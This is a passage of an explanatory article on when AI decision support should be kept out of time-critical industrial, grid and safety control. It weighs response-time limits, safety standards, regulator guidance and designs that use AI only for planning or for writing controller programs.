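# When AI Decision Support Should Be Excluded from Time-Critical Operational Control

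## Control loops, deadlines and the time available to act

Operational control is the continuous running of a physical or technical system by measuring its state and acting on it. Grid operators do this when they keep generation equal to demand, and an anti-lock brake does it with no person involved. A decision support system informs such control or recommends an action, whereas a system that carries out the action itself is automated control. Some of these decisions are time-critical, meaning that after a certain moment even the best answer is useless because, for example, a generator has already tripped or a pressure vessel has burst. Artificial intelligence (AI) can improve such decisions, but it takes time to produce an answer, and having a person check that answer adds to the delay.

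The time an AI system needs to produce an output depends on the kind of AI. Small trained models turn a set of measurements into an output within milliseconds. Large language models (LLMs) generate text step by step, so their response time grows with the length of their reasoning and may reach many seconds. The two kinds differ enough that a judgement about one does not apply to the other.

### Where decision support enters the loop

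The basic unit of operational control is the control loop, which measures, decides and acts. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on computers that monitor or control physical equipment, describes how a loop works. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which calculates a command from that value and a target, called the set point. An actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries out the command, and the sensor measures the resulting change in the process. Loops can also be nested, so that a slower supervisory loop chooses the set point for a faster one. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

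In some systems, a person operates the actuator in response to a sensor reading. For example, a sensor in a server room reports a high temperature, and someone in the control centre switches on extra cooling. NIST still counts this as operational technology, with a human in the loop, meaning that the action needs a person before it takes effect.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, gives examples of AI at several levels of a plant's systems. Some local controllers run lightweight, pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help to hold a known safe state. One level up, predictive models flag early equipment faults for operators. Site-wide systems may recommend actions to operators, which is decision support in the strict sense. LLMs typically run further away, in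 the business network, and work on data exported from the plant. The agencies warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, and that this matters more where the AI takes an active part in control.

An adviser placed between measuring and acting therefore adds two delays to the loop, its own and that of the person who reads it.

### The response-time test

The time available runs from the detectable start of a problem until nothing can prevent the harm any longer. The response time is the whole delay from observation to effect. A control arrangement is fast enough only if

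*sensing + computing + human checking + actuation < time available*

and the left-hand side has to be the worst-case response time, the longest delay that can occur. An automatic function has no human-checking term. A conventional controller has a computing term so small that engineers can often neglect it.

Delays in collecting data are easy to overlook. Control rooms on the North American grid typically collect their data every two to six seconds, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), written by a subcommittee of NERC, the continent's grid reliability body. An AI adviser that reads those data may start several seconds behind events, however fast its model is.

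The insistence on the worst case comes from real-time computing, the branch of computer science in which a result counts as correct only if it also arrives on time. Lipari and Palopoli (2015) explain in *Real-Time scheduling* that a program's longest running time on a modern processor can be orders of magnitude above its average but occur very rarely. A trial that records typical delays may never include such a run.

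A program that overruns can also delay others on the same processor. Lipari and Palopoli give an example with three programs. The first needs 1 unit of time in every 4, the second 2 in every 5 and the third 2 in every 6. Together they need 1/4 + 2/5 + 2/6, or 98.3 per cent, of the processor's time, and with suitable scheduling all three finish on time. If the first program needs 2 units instead of 1, demand rises to 123 per cent, and in their worked schedule three such overruns make all three programs late. An AI program that shares a processor with a controller could make the controller late in the same way, unless the designer gives each a fixed time budget.

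A hard deadline is one that a system must always meet, because a miss counts as a failure of the whole system and can be catastrophic. An answer that arrives after a hard deadline has no value, however good it is. Many deadlines are softer. If a video player decodes a frame late, the viewer sees a few odd blocks on the screen. When a control system misses a deadline, the actuator may reuse the previous command, and the system may tolerate one miss but become unstable after many in a row. How many it can tolerate depends on the physics of the plant as well as the software.

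A fallback action is the preset action a system takes when no valid answer arrives in time, such as reusing the last command or substituting a standard value. Designers may also let a simple, verified monitor take over from a complex controller, an approach called runtime assurance. Where possible, a fallback action should lead to a safe state, a condition such as stopped or shut down in which the system can remain without causing harm. Holding a valve at its last position does not guarantee a safe state. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe state within reach because they cannot simply stop.

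### Process safety time

The process industries call the time available "process safety time". EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, cites the international standard IEC 61508, which defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. A safety function is an action, usually automatic, meant to prevent physical harm, and functional safety is the engineering discipline concerned with such automatic functions. EEMUA adds that the safety system should be able to respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions.

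In practice, engineers often start counting later than the definition specifies. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for safety engineers, counts from when the safety function trips, because it may be impossible to tell when the initiating event happened. An article in the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade journal, splits process safety time into the time before the trip and the time left for the safety function afterwards, which is the only part available to a system that waits for the trip.

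Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, also count from the alarm setting. Their estimate is

*process safety time = (hazardous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change*

The value at which a vessel fails is often uncertain, so engineers use its design limit instead. They then check their estimate of the time available to act in a dynamic simulation, because real processes seldom change at a constant rate.

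One of their cases is a distillation column in a para-xylene plant. It normally runs at 0.6 barg (bar above atmospheric pressure), its alarm is at 0.9 barg and its maximum allowable pressure is 5.3 barg. In the simulated accident, a valve shuts off the vapour outlet at the top and the pressure climbs. Suppose it climbs by 0.5 bar a minute, a rate invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The process safety time, counted from the alarm, is then (5.3 − 0.9) ÷ 0.5 = 8.8 minutes. Counted from the failure, it would be 9.4 minutes, because the pressure takes 36 seconds to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 barg.

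An operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. For a safety alarm, Akintoye and Harrow recommend allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this, a figure they take from EEMUA's guide to alarm systems. The column's operator would have 8.8 minutes, less than half of the lower figure. To leave 20 minutes, the column's pressure could rise by no more than 0.22 bar a minute.

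Akintoye and Harrow simulated three accidents: the overpressure in the column, overheating at a compressor outlet, and a falling liquid level at the bottom of the column. In all three, the process safety time was "well below" the minimum recommended in a guideline, and they concluded that these alarms could not count as an effective layer of protection. They did not time any operators. The finding also does not rule people out of safety functions in general, since HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator, accepts an operator's response to an alarm on certain conditions.

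An automatic function is much quicker. For a shutdown after a loss of spray water, PTQ gives an estimated response of 15 to 60 seconds. Even 60 seconds is only about a ninth of the column's 8.8 minutes. Engineers still want a wide margin, and a common rule of thumb is to keep the response below half the process safety time. Dearden says the margin is needed because equipment ages. Valves stick, sensors foul, and a function that passed its test when new may fail it years later. The 50 per cent rule allows for a response that slows by about 7 per cent a year over ten years. Dearden would rather add up the sensor, logic and valve delays expected at the end of their service life, and require the total to fit within the process safety time.

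Engineers thus already exclude people from functions for which they are too slow, without claiming that people decide badly. The same arithmetic applies to AI, with results that depend on the case. If an LLM needed 30 seconds to produce advice about the column, it would use about 6 per cent of the 8.8 minutes available. That delay would be acceptable, but the 20 minutes for the operator to act on the advice would exceed the time available.

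### From milliseconds to days on the electricity grid

The electricity grid requires decisions on almost every timescale. Its frequency, 50 or 60 cycles a second, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanisms that respond in turn after the sudden loss of a power station. The spinning generators slow down and release some of their stored energy, which gives the next mechanism a few seconds to act. Governors, the speed regulators on the generators, then feed more power to the turbines and stop the frequency from falling further. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of selected generators until the frequency returns to its target. Dispatch, the periodic choice of how much each plant should produce, comes last.

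Equipment faults require an even faster response. According to *Thinking fast and slow* (Mathur, 2026), a protective relay, which opens a circuit breaker when it detects excessive current, works in 16 to 32 milliseconds. The paper's timescales also cover dispatch and long-term planning. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), on data centres and the grid, adds unit commitment, the decision about which power plants to run.

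| Function | What it does | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Cuts off a faulty circuit | 16–32 milliseconds | Mathur |
| Inertia | Slows the change in frequency | 0–12 seconds | NERC |
| Primary control | Stops the fall in frequency | 10–60 seconds | NERC |
| Secondary control | Restores the target frequency | 1–10 minutes | NERC |
| Dispatch | Sets the output of each plant | Minutes | Mathur |
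| Unit commitment | Decides which plants run | Hours | *From Barrier to Bridge* |
| Long-term planning | Allocates resources and infrastructure | Days | Mathur |

The boundaries in the table are approximate. Governors begin to act within the first few seconds, well before the 10 seconds listed. Mathur measures automatic generation control, the main form of secondary control, in seconds, while NERC measures it in minutes. Mathur is probably timing the control software, which recalculates the imbalance at least every six seconds, while NERC is probably timing the generators, which need minutes to correct it.

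Slow and fast functions can work side by side if the fast one does not wait for the slow one. *GridPilot* (2026) describes a design for AI computing centres that cut their power use to support the grid. The Nordic countries require providers of their fastest reserve to deliver it in full within 700 milliseconds of the frequency dropping below 49.7 hertz. In the worked example, a 10-megawatt centre has promised a cut of 2 megawatts. A simple direct path writes new power limits to every processor 6 milliseconds after the trigger, and after 97 milliseconds a processor board's power has moved at least 95 per cent of the way to its new target. A predictive model that runs once a second then rebalances the load, and another layer picks an operating point for the next hour. The direct path meets the deadline because it bypasses both. However, the 97 milliseconds are a median over 90 trials, and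 the response-time test calls for the longest delay. An LLM that needed 30 seconds would take more than 40 times as long as the deadline allows, not counting the time needed to check its answer.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows the test failing in practice. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the expert panel's briefing on its final report, the first major group of generators tripped at 12:32:57. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds later, at 12:33:21. Voltage was too high, and Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage. About 58 per cent of their capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators could not connect the rest in time because they switch it by hand. The panel lists this as one of several causes.

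Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers, started in both countries, but this fast response could not stop the collapse because it corrects a shortage of power and the problem was too much voltage. The first significant voltage variations appeared at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, so operators had time to prepare even though they had none to react. Preparation was not simple, however. Power Magazine reported that operators had taken some reactors out of service only minutes before the collapse, when the voltage was too low.

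### Four views on where AI belongs

According to NIST's design considerations for operational technology, human oversight and control are essential in most safety-critical operations, but humans may be unable to meet the timing requirements reliably, so automatic controllers may be necessary. Engineers resolved this conflict long ago for relays and governors, whose logic is simple enough to verify in advance. It remains unresolved for AI, and people who work on these systems take four positions on it.

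- **Exclusion:** AI should have no part in time-critical control, not even as an adviser.
- **Planning only:** AI may help to choose actions and rules ahead of need, while conventional controllers and trained people execute them.
- **Advice:** AI may recommend actions as events unfold, provided that a person decides whether to carry them out.
- **Autonomous action:** AI should act alone where a person would be too slow and a late response would do harm.

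## The case for keeping AI out of time-critical control

Engineers usually want a safety function to be simple, to be separate from the ordinary control system, to act within a known time, and to be fully testable before they rely on it. People who want to exclude AI from time-critical control argue that present AI falls short on all four counts, LLMs most of all. Their case is that even if AI decides well on average, nobody can show in advance how often it will be wrong or late, and an emergency leaves no time to correct it.

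### Why engineers prefer simple safety functions

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that a technology should be as simple as possible so that engineers can analyse and understand how it may fail. AI may needlessly complicate a system that was straightforward without it.

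Testing can also prove more about a simple system than a complex one. Suppose a trip cuts the heat to a distillation column when the pressure passes a limit. If the sensor reports the pressure as a 12-bit number, the trip has 4,096 possible inputs, and an engineer can try them all. A model that reads a greyscale image of only 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has about 10 to the power of 1,888 possible inputs, and testers can try only a minute fraction of them. They also cannot assume that the model behaves sensibly between two inputs that it handled well, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator. Adelard considers it very unlikely that testing alone could give the necessary confidence in an AI component.

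A test also needs a right answer to compare with the output. Engineers can specify one for every pressure the trip might read. They usually cannot for a trained model, and Adelard points out that if they could, they could probably build the function without AI. The training data then serve as the specification, and emergencies are rare in most training data. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that learning may overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. Adelard likewise expects more surprises on poorly represented inputs, such as those that arise when another component has failed, but a safety function has to work in those conditions.

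A programmer can usually correct a fault in conventional software without disturbing the rest, but retraining a model to fix an error may change its behaviour on every input, including those it handled correctly before. Engineers must then repeat all the tests. The regulators also believe there is no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Engineers need that figure to work out how much protection a safety function provides and whether a plant needs more.

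Nuclear plants also need their several layers of defence to be independent, so that one failure does not disable them all. An AI system that reads the same sensors as the controller may be misled by the same faulty reading. If several reactors use the same model, one flaw could affect all of them, which the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call a common-cause failure.

These objections are strong against LLMs and models that keep learning in service, but much weaker against a small, fixed model with few inputs. Many small neural networks perform the same number of operations on every input, which makes their timing fairly predictable, and a network with only two or three inputs is much easier to test than one that reads images. An LLM's response time is less predictable, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that keeps learning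 in service is even harder to approve, because its behaviour can drift away from what the engineers tested.

### The December 2025 guidance

Nine government agencies from seven countries endorsed part of this argument in voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC published it on 3 December 2025 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

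Its firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. Neither reason concerns speed, so both would apply to a faster LLM. The agencies also worry about false information reaching the people who make decisions. That concern would apply to an LLM that only advises, but the quoted statement covers only LLMs that make safety decisions.

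The agencies also warn that AI may miss strict deadlines and that running supervisory control in the cloud can delay the data. They ask owners to test AI for latency before using it, and they urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other points at which a person can step in.

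The agencies also ask owners to set thresholds at which control reverts to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. Every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. In the earlier example of a column with 8.8 minutes between alarm and hazard, an operator who needs 20 minutes could not take over in time, so only an automatic fallback would help. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run the plant without it, so manual control may get worse over the years. The threshold has to be early enough to leave time for the switch and for the fallback system to act.

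The agencies arrange examples of current and potential AI uses by the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels. The lowest levels are closest to the physical process.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to identify significant deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate a process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state |
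| 2: Local supervision | Control-room systems and operator displays | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Production management and stored plant data | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Ordinary company computers | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and business data |

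The table describes typical uses, and the agencies do not present it as a list of permitted ones. Still, it clearly separates predictive models, at levels 0 to 3, from LLMs, at levels 4 and 5. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out without giving outside systems lasting access to the plant. If such a link is one-way, an LLM in the business network cannot command a valve directly, however quickly it answers. Its advice can reach the plant only through a person or another channel.

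### Where the guidance stops short of exclusion

The table includes small pre-trained models in local controllers. One of their tasks is to help maintain a known safe state, which is close to what a safety function does. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore do not support excluding all machine learning from fast control, though they would almost certainly keep LLMs away from safety decisions.

Their definition of AI makes a blanket exclusion harder still, because it includes ordinary rule-based automation, such as the ladder logic in programmable controllers, and some of the safety systems now used to shut plants down. An owner who took "no AI" literally under this definition would have to remove working protection. A workable exclusion has to name what it excludes, for example LLMs, or any function whose behaviour comes from training data.

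The second difficulty is that human oversight adds delay. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. A person may improve safety by noticing that the AI has misread the situation, but an AI that already misses the deadline will miss it by more if it has to wait for that check.

The advice makes better sense if the agencies mean that slow AI should not control anything directly, and that a person should judge whether its output is still relevant when it arrives. That would work for a maintenance decision or an adjustment that can wait half an hour, but not for a protective relay. Adelard has a stricter standard for human oversight, which it considers effective only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then reach a safe state. Its example is the safety driver in an autonomous vehicle, who must notice a dangerous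 manoeuvre early enough to stop the car or avoid the collision.

### Three uses of AI in functional safety

Functional-safety standards classify AI by the job it does. ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes three uses, and the distillation column can illustrate each.

- **Inside a safety function:** A trained model recognises from several readings that the vapour outlet has closed, and it shuts off the heat.
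- **Under a conventional safety function:** AI adjusts the column to save energy, while an ordinary pressure trip shuts off the heat if the pressure rises too far.
- **As a design tool:** AI helps engineers to write the logic of the trip, which they check and install before the column runs.

The result of the response-time test depends on how the AI is used. When the model is inside the safety function, its worst-case delay counts against the time available. When a conventional trip protects the column, the trip has to be fast enough to counter anything the AI does, and a late answer from the AI wastes energy but doesn't reduce safety. A design tool has no deadline during operation because its work is finished by then.

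People who want AI out of safety functions would reject only the first use. Those who hold the full exclusion view, that AI should have no part in time-critical control, would also reject the second use wherever the AI's adjustments are time-critical. Both groups could accept AI as a design tool, provided that engineers can verify what it produces.

ISO/IEC do not ban any of the three. TR 5469 gives developers information, including a scheme that compares risk by the type of AI and by how much it affects the system. It also notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The general standard IEC 61508 had no usable information on the subject, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation. Engineers usually justify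 a safety function by showing that it meets a standard, so for those who need approval, the lack of guidance can have much the same effect as a ban.

The successor, TS 22440, is meant to fill the gap. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains that a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it. The new standard keeps the same three uses. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to the project entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The text can still change.

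Written requirements may not settle the technical problem. Ladkin (2024), commenting on TR 5469 in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observed that how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems is an open question. A session abstract from exida, a functional-safety company, describes the path to safety systems with AI as longer than experts first expected and leaves open whether the proposed methods are adequate or the crucial ones are still to be found.

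### Nuclear and aviation rules

Nuclear regulators come close to the exclusion view in their reasoning, though not in their rules. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC classify AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. They treat serious failures differently depending on whether people can check the output before it is used. AI that helps to design or maintain a safety system may produce a dangerous error, but engineers have time to find it. People may be unable to verify the output of AI-optimised control and protection algorithms within a reasonable time, in which case either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it does not.

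The regulators add that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that any use of AI would be very hard to justify. They also state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so it does not prohibit anything.

American nuclear rules contain no general exclusion either. The NRC, the US regulator, examined its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient to accommodate AI, with some areas that need clarification. The analysis behind this finding, summarised in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, identified potential gaps in 71 guides, many of them passages that assume a person will carry out a task. Most regulations, however, require only that someone or something complete the task. The clearest restrictions apply to calculations of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, where the rules call for physics-based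 models. Those rules limit how engineers analyse a reactor and do not address AI in real-time control.

In Britain, an operator has to show that the developers of a computer-based safety system followed excellent practice and that independent assessors have examined the result. Adelard sees problems with meeting both requirements for AI, because good practice is still changing and independent assessors can often do little more than test a trained model from the outside. These requirements can keep AI out of the most important functions even if no rule mentions it.

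Attitudes in the nuclear industry have nevertheless shifted quickly. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together, whereas now even regulators embrace AI. Participants in an international nuclear project saw significant value in AI for real-time monitoring but found such uses hard to justify technically, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. They also judged that an explainable model is not enough where the safety consequences are high.

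By 2023, aviation bodies were working towards certifying AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists AS6983, a process standard for developing and approving safety-related aeronautical products that contain AI, and a working group of the European body EUROCAE with a similar task. Neither entry restricts real-time functions. A standard for approving such products would make little sense if none were expected to qualify.

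### The protection that exclusion gives up

The main objection to exclusion is that it can lead to deaths where existing automation is weak. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the dilemma on an engineers' mailing list (Kindermann 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). If an accident happened today, he expects people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI. One day he may instead have to explain why he did not use AI that would have prevented the accident. Some of his colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for applications with simpler inputs than those of a self-driving car.

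The nuclear regulators accept part of this reasoning. Their example is work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure where people handle hazardous material through gloves. If AI takes over the work, it may damage the enclosure, but that risk could be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose for the workers. Excluding AI would then leave workers exposed to radiation to avoid the smaller risk.

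Supporters of exclusion can reply that the first response to weak automation should be to improve it. In the Iberian blackout, for example, operators switched shunt reactors by hand, and a conventional automatic switch that responds to high voltage would have removed the delay without AI. In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise owners to check whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to a more complex one.

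A second proposal is to add AI on top of the existing safety functions and count on none of its protection, so that nobody needs to know its failure rate. But an extra layer can also do harm. False alarms distract operators, and unnecessary shutdowns strain other equipment. The regulators describe an AI system that only advises on turbine maintenance. If it recommends too little maintenance, the turbine trips more often, which trips the reactor and makes its safety systems act more often than they should. Even an advisory system far from the control loop can therefore weaken protection, and engineers would have to examine those effects before concluding that the extra layer does no harm.

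The reply that owners should improve their conventional automation is weakest where no conventional function can do the job. A pressure trip needs one reading and one limit, but nobody has written a simple rule that recognises a pedestrian in a camera image. Owners in that position can use AI and restrict what it may do, for example by letting it brake but not accelerate. They can also slow the activity until a person or a simpler sensor is fast enough, or accept the hazard without automatic protection. Anyone who still favours exclusion here has to show that slowing the activity or accepting the hazard is safer than using the AI.

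## The case for planning with AI and executing without it

Supporters of the planning-only view would use AI only as a design tool in all operational control. AI could work on a decision for hours or days beforehand, engineers would check the result, and conventional controllers and trained people would apply it when the time came. The AI's slowness would not delay the response to an emergency, and reviewers would have a chance to catch its errors. But somebody would have to foresee the situation well enough to prepare for it.

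### Deciding before the emergency

High-hazard industries planned their emergency responses in advance long before they had AI. Airline crews carry checklists for engine fires, and nuclear operators follow written emergency procedures. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plants rewrote their procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out which accident they faced.

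Electricity grids have a more formal version, the N-1 rule. The *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* defines it as the rule that equipment still running after a contingency, such as the loss of a line or generator, must be able to cope without exceeding its security limits. Suppose two identical lines can each carry 500 megawatts. The operator limits their combined flow to 500 megawatts instead of 1,000, so that if one line fails, the other can take the whole load without anyone having to make a decision.

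*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets out how operators apply the rule. Each operator keeps a list of contingencies, checks the grid against it at least every 15 minutes and prepares remedial actions for the dangerous ones. Some of these actions can wait until the failure has happened, but if that might be too late, the operator has to restore compliance beforehand. In effect, operators apply the response-time test in advance to every failure on the list. They do the same for short circuits that could destabilise a wide area, calculating how soon the grid would become unstable and making sure the protection clears the fault before then.

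AI could help with planning, for example by finding better remedial actions. If its answer came a minute late, the operator would still have the previous plan.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that designers of tightly coupled systems have to build in buffers and substitutes beforehand. In these systems, each step quickly triggers the next, in a fixed order and with little slack, so people can rarely improvise. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, they can pause or find a substitute for whatever is missing.

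Perrow doubted that this would be enough. In some systems, failures also combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and staff then need the freedom to work out what is happening. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both this freedom and the prescribed responses that tight coupling requires, so tightly coupled systems prone to such failures would inevitably have accidents.

Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous systems with very few serious accidents. Their cases included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, 1991) describes how such organisations change their way of working. Routine work follows the hierarchy. When the pace rises, authority shifts to the people with the most relevant skill, and in an emergency everyone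 takes up a rehearsed role.

The rehearsed roles support using AI only for planning. The shift of authority counts against the strictest form of that view, because it means trained people can adapt during an event. Adapting takes time, though, and grid operators cannot postpone a voltage surge the way a carrier's crew can send a landing aircraft around for another attempt.

### Robots with fast and slow layers

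Robot designers faced the same problem in the 1980s. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that early robots modelled their surroundings, made a complete plan and then carried it out. The surroundings could change while the robot was planning. If one step went wrong, the robot carried on with the next, and researchers sometimes had to chase it to press the emergency stop.

At least three groups independently arrived at a design with three parts that run at the same time:

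- **Controller:** Simple feedback loops connect sensors to motors, for example to follow a wall. Each cycle has to finish within a short, fixed time.
- **Sequencer:** This part chooses which loop is active and switches between loops as conditions change. It does not search through possible futures.
- **Deliberator:** Slow work such as route planning happens here. The robot may switch behaviour several times before an answer arrives.

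Gat's example is Alfred, the only robot to complete a coffee-delivery event in a maze at a 1993 contest. Its deliberator planned routes and compared the turns the robot had made with a map. Meanwhile, the controller constantly ran a safety rule that slowed the robot near obstacles and stopped it when one was too close, so a slow route calculation could not delay the stop.

Gat measures "fast" and "slow" against the rate at which the environment changes. A fast enough planner could run inside the controller, although in 1998 Gat knew of none that could keep up with realistic environments. The boundary between planning and execution therefore depends on the task, and it may move as AI gets faster.

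Some newer robots use trained models for both planning and execution. GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, and Hi Robot, a system for following open-ended instructions, each pair a slower model that interprets the task with a faster one that controls movement. This departs from the view that AI should only plan, because the slow model keeps working during the task and the fast controller is itself AI. The division saves time, but engineers still have to show that the fast model's timing and errors are acceptable.

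### ACAS X and its table of answers

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X completes its deliberation before take-off. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses a large collection of hand-written rules to tell pilots when to climb or descend. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how their team replaced those rules with a table:

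1. Engineers model how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including the uncertainty in both. They divide the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, which describe the aircraft's positions and velocities.
2. They give each outcome a cost, which is large for a near-collision and small for an alert. Reversing an earlier instruction also has a cost.
3. A computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each earlier state, it finds the action with the lowest expected cost.
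4. It stores the best action for every state in the table.

The calculation in step 3 is

*V(s) = minimum over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]*

Here *V(s)* is the expected cost from state *s* onwards, *c(s, a)* is the immediate cost of action *a*, and *P(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. The computer works backwards, so it has already calculated *V(s′)* before it calculates *V(s)*. This method, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible path without listing them all.

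The whole calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In the air, the system estimates the current state and looks up the answer in the table once a second. The lookup is fast enough for pilots 30 seconds from a collision, when a 10-minute calculation would be useless.

The table can also allow for the pilot's delay. In a simplified example, pilots need exactly 5 seconds to respond, so the best action with less than 5 seconds left is to issue no alert. The real model uses a range of delays.

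In simulations, ACAS X had a 47 per cent lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. It did worse on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, which the engineers had not explicitly modelled. There it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. A precomputed answer can be fast and exactly optimal for the model but unsuitable for the real situation.

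Because the logic is in a table, authorities can certify it and manufacturers can update it without changing the code. Researchers have since compressed similar tables into neural networks, which brings back the problem of verifying a trained model.

### LLMs that write rules and programs

An LLM that is too slow to control something may still be able to write instructions for a faster system. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with six types of video game. The slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, takes about 19 seconds to respond, while the fast one, Jev, takes about half a second. The slow model plays most of the games better if they pause while it thinks, but it falls behind when they keep running.

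The TORSI method therefore uses the slow model only between games. Jev plays first, and the slow model studies Jev's failures. It returns to saved moments, tries other actions with the game paused or slowed, and drafts general rules, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev then tries the drafts at normal speed, and the slow model revises them. New rules replace the old ones only if they raise the average score on a separate set of tasks, after which Jev plays without the slow model.

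After two rounds, Jev's average score on test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19 out of 100. Practice seems to have been essential. One round left the score at 13.08 when the slow model wrote rules only from the records of failed games, but raised it to 19.35 when both models practiced. The check on new rules also helped. In one obstacle game, the second round's rules scored 26 on the separate tasks, while the first round's had scored 47, so the system kept the earlier version.

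A score of 24 is still low, and all the test tasks came from the same six game types. TORSI also needs saved states or an environment it can reset. A grid operator cannot replay a real blackout, so the rules would have to come from a simulator, and they might fail wherever the simulator differs from the grid.

TORSI removes the slow model from execution but keeps Jev, which is also AI. *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, November 2026) removes AI from execution altogether. An LLM writes an ordinary control program, runs it in a simulation and revises the code based on the results. The best version then runs on a standard processor without the LLM.

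They tested the method on 27 simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, each scored from 0 to 1. The starting programs averaged 0.204, and the best LLM raised this to 0.728. PPO, a common method that trains a neural network by trial and error, reached 0.656. The better of two decision models that chose an action at every step, without training on the tasks, reached 0.239. The LLM's learning sessions took 23 hours in total, after which the programs completed all the tests in 96 seconds.

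Zheng, Ren and He also explain how a program can outperform the LLM that wrote it. Let *C* be a system's score if time did not matter, and *L* the score that it loses through delay. Its real score is *C − L*, so the program does better when

*C(LLM) − C(program) < L(LLM) − L(program)*

Suppose an LLM would score 0.9 with unlimited time but loses 0.5 through delay. Its real score is 0.4, so a program that scores 0.7 with almost no delay does better. The experiment did not test this comparison directly, because the LLMs never controlled the tasks live. The tasks are also classic public ones, so the LLMs' training data probably included solutions to them, which would be less likely for a chemical plant's control problem.

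Even so, a program suits functional safety better than most trained models do. Engineers can read its logic and test its branches, and they can usually bound its running time more easily than an LLM's.

### An LLM that adjusts the rules during operation

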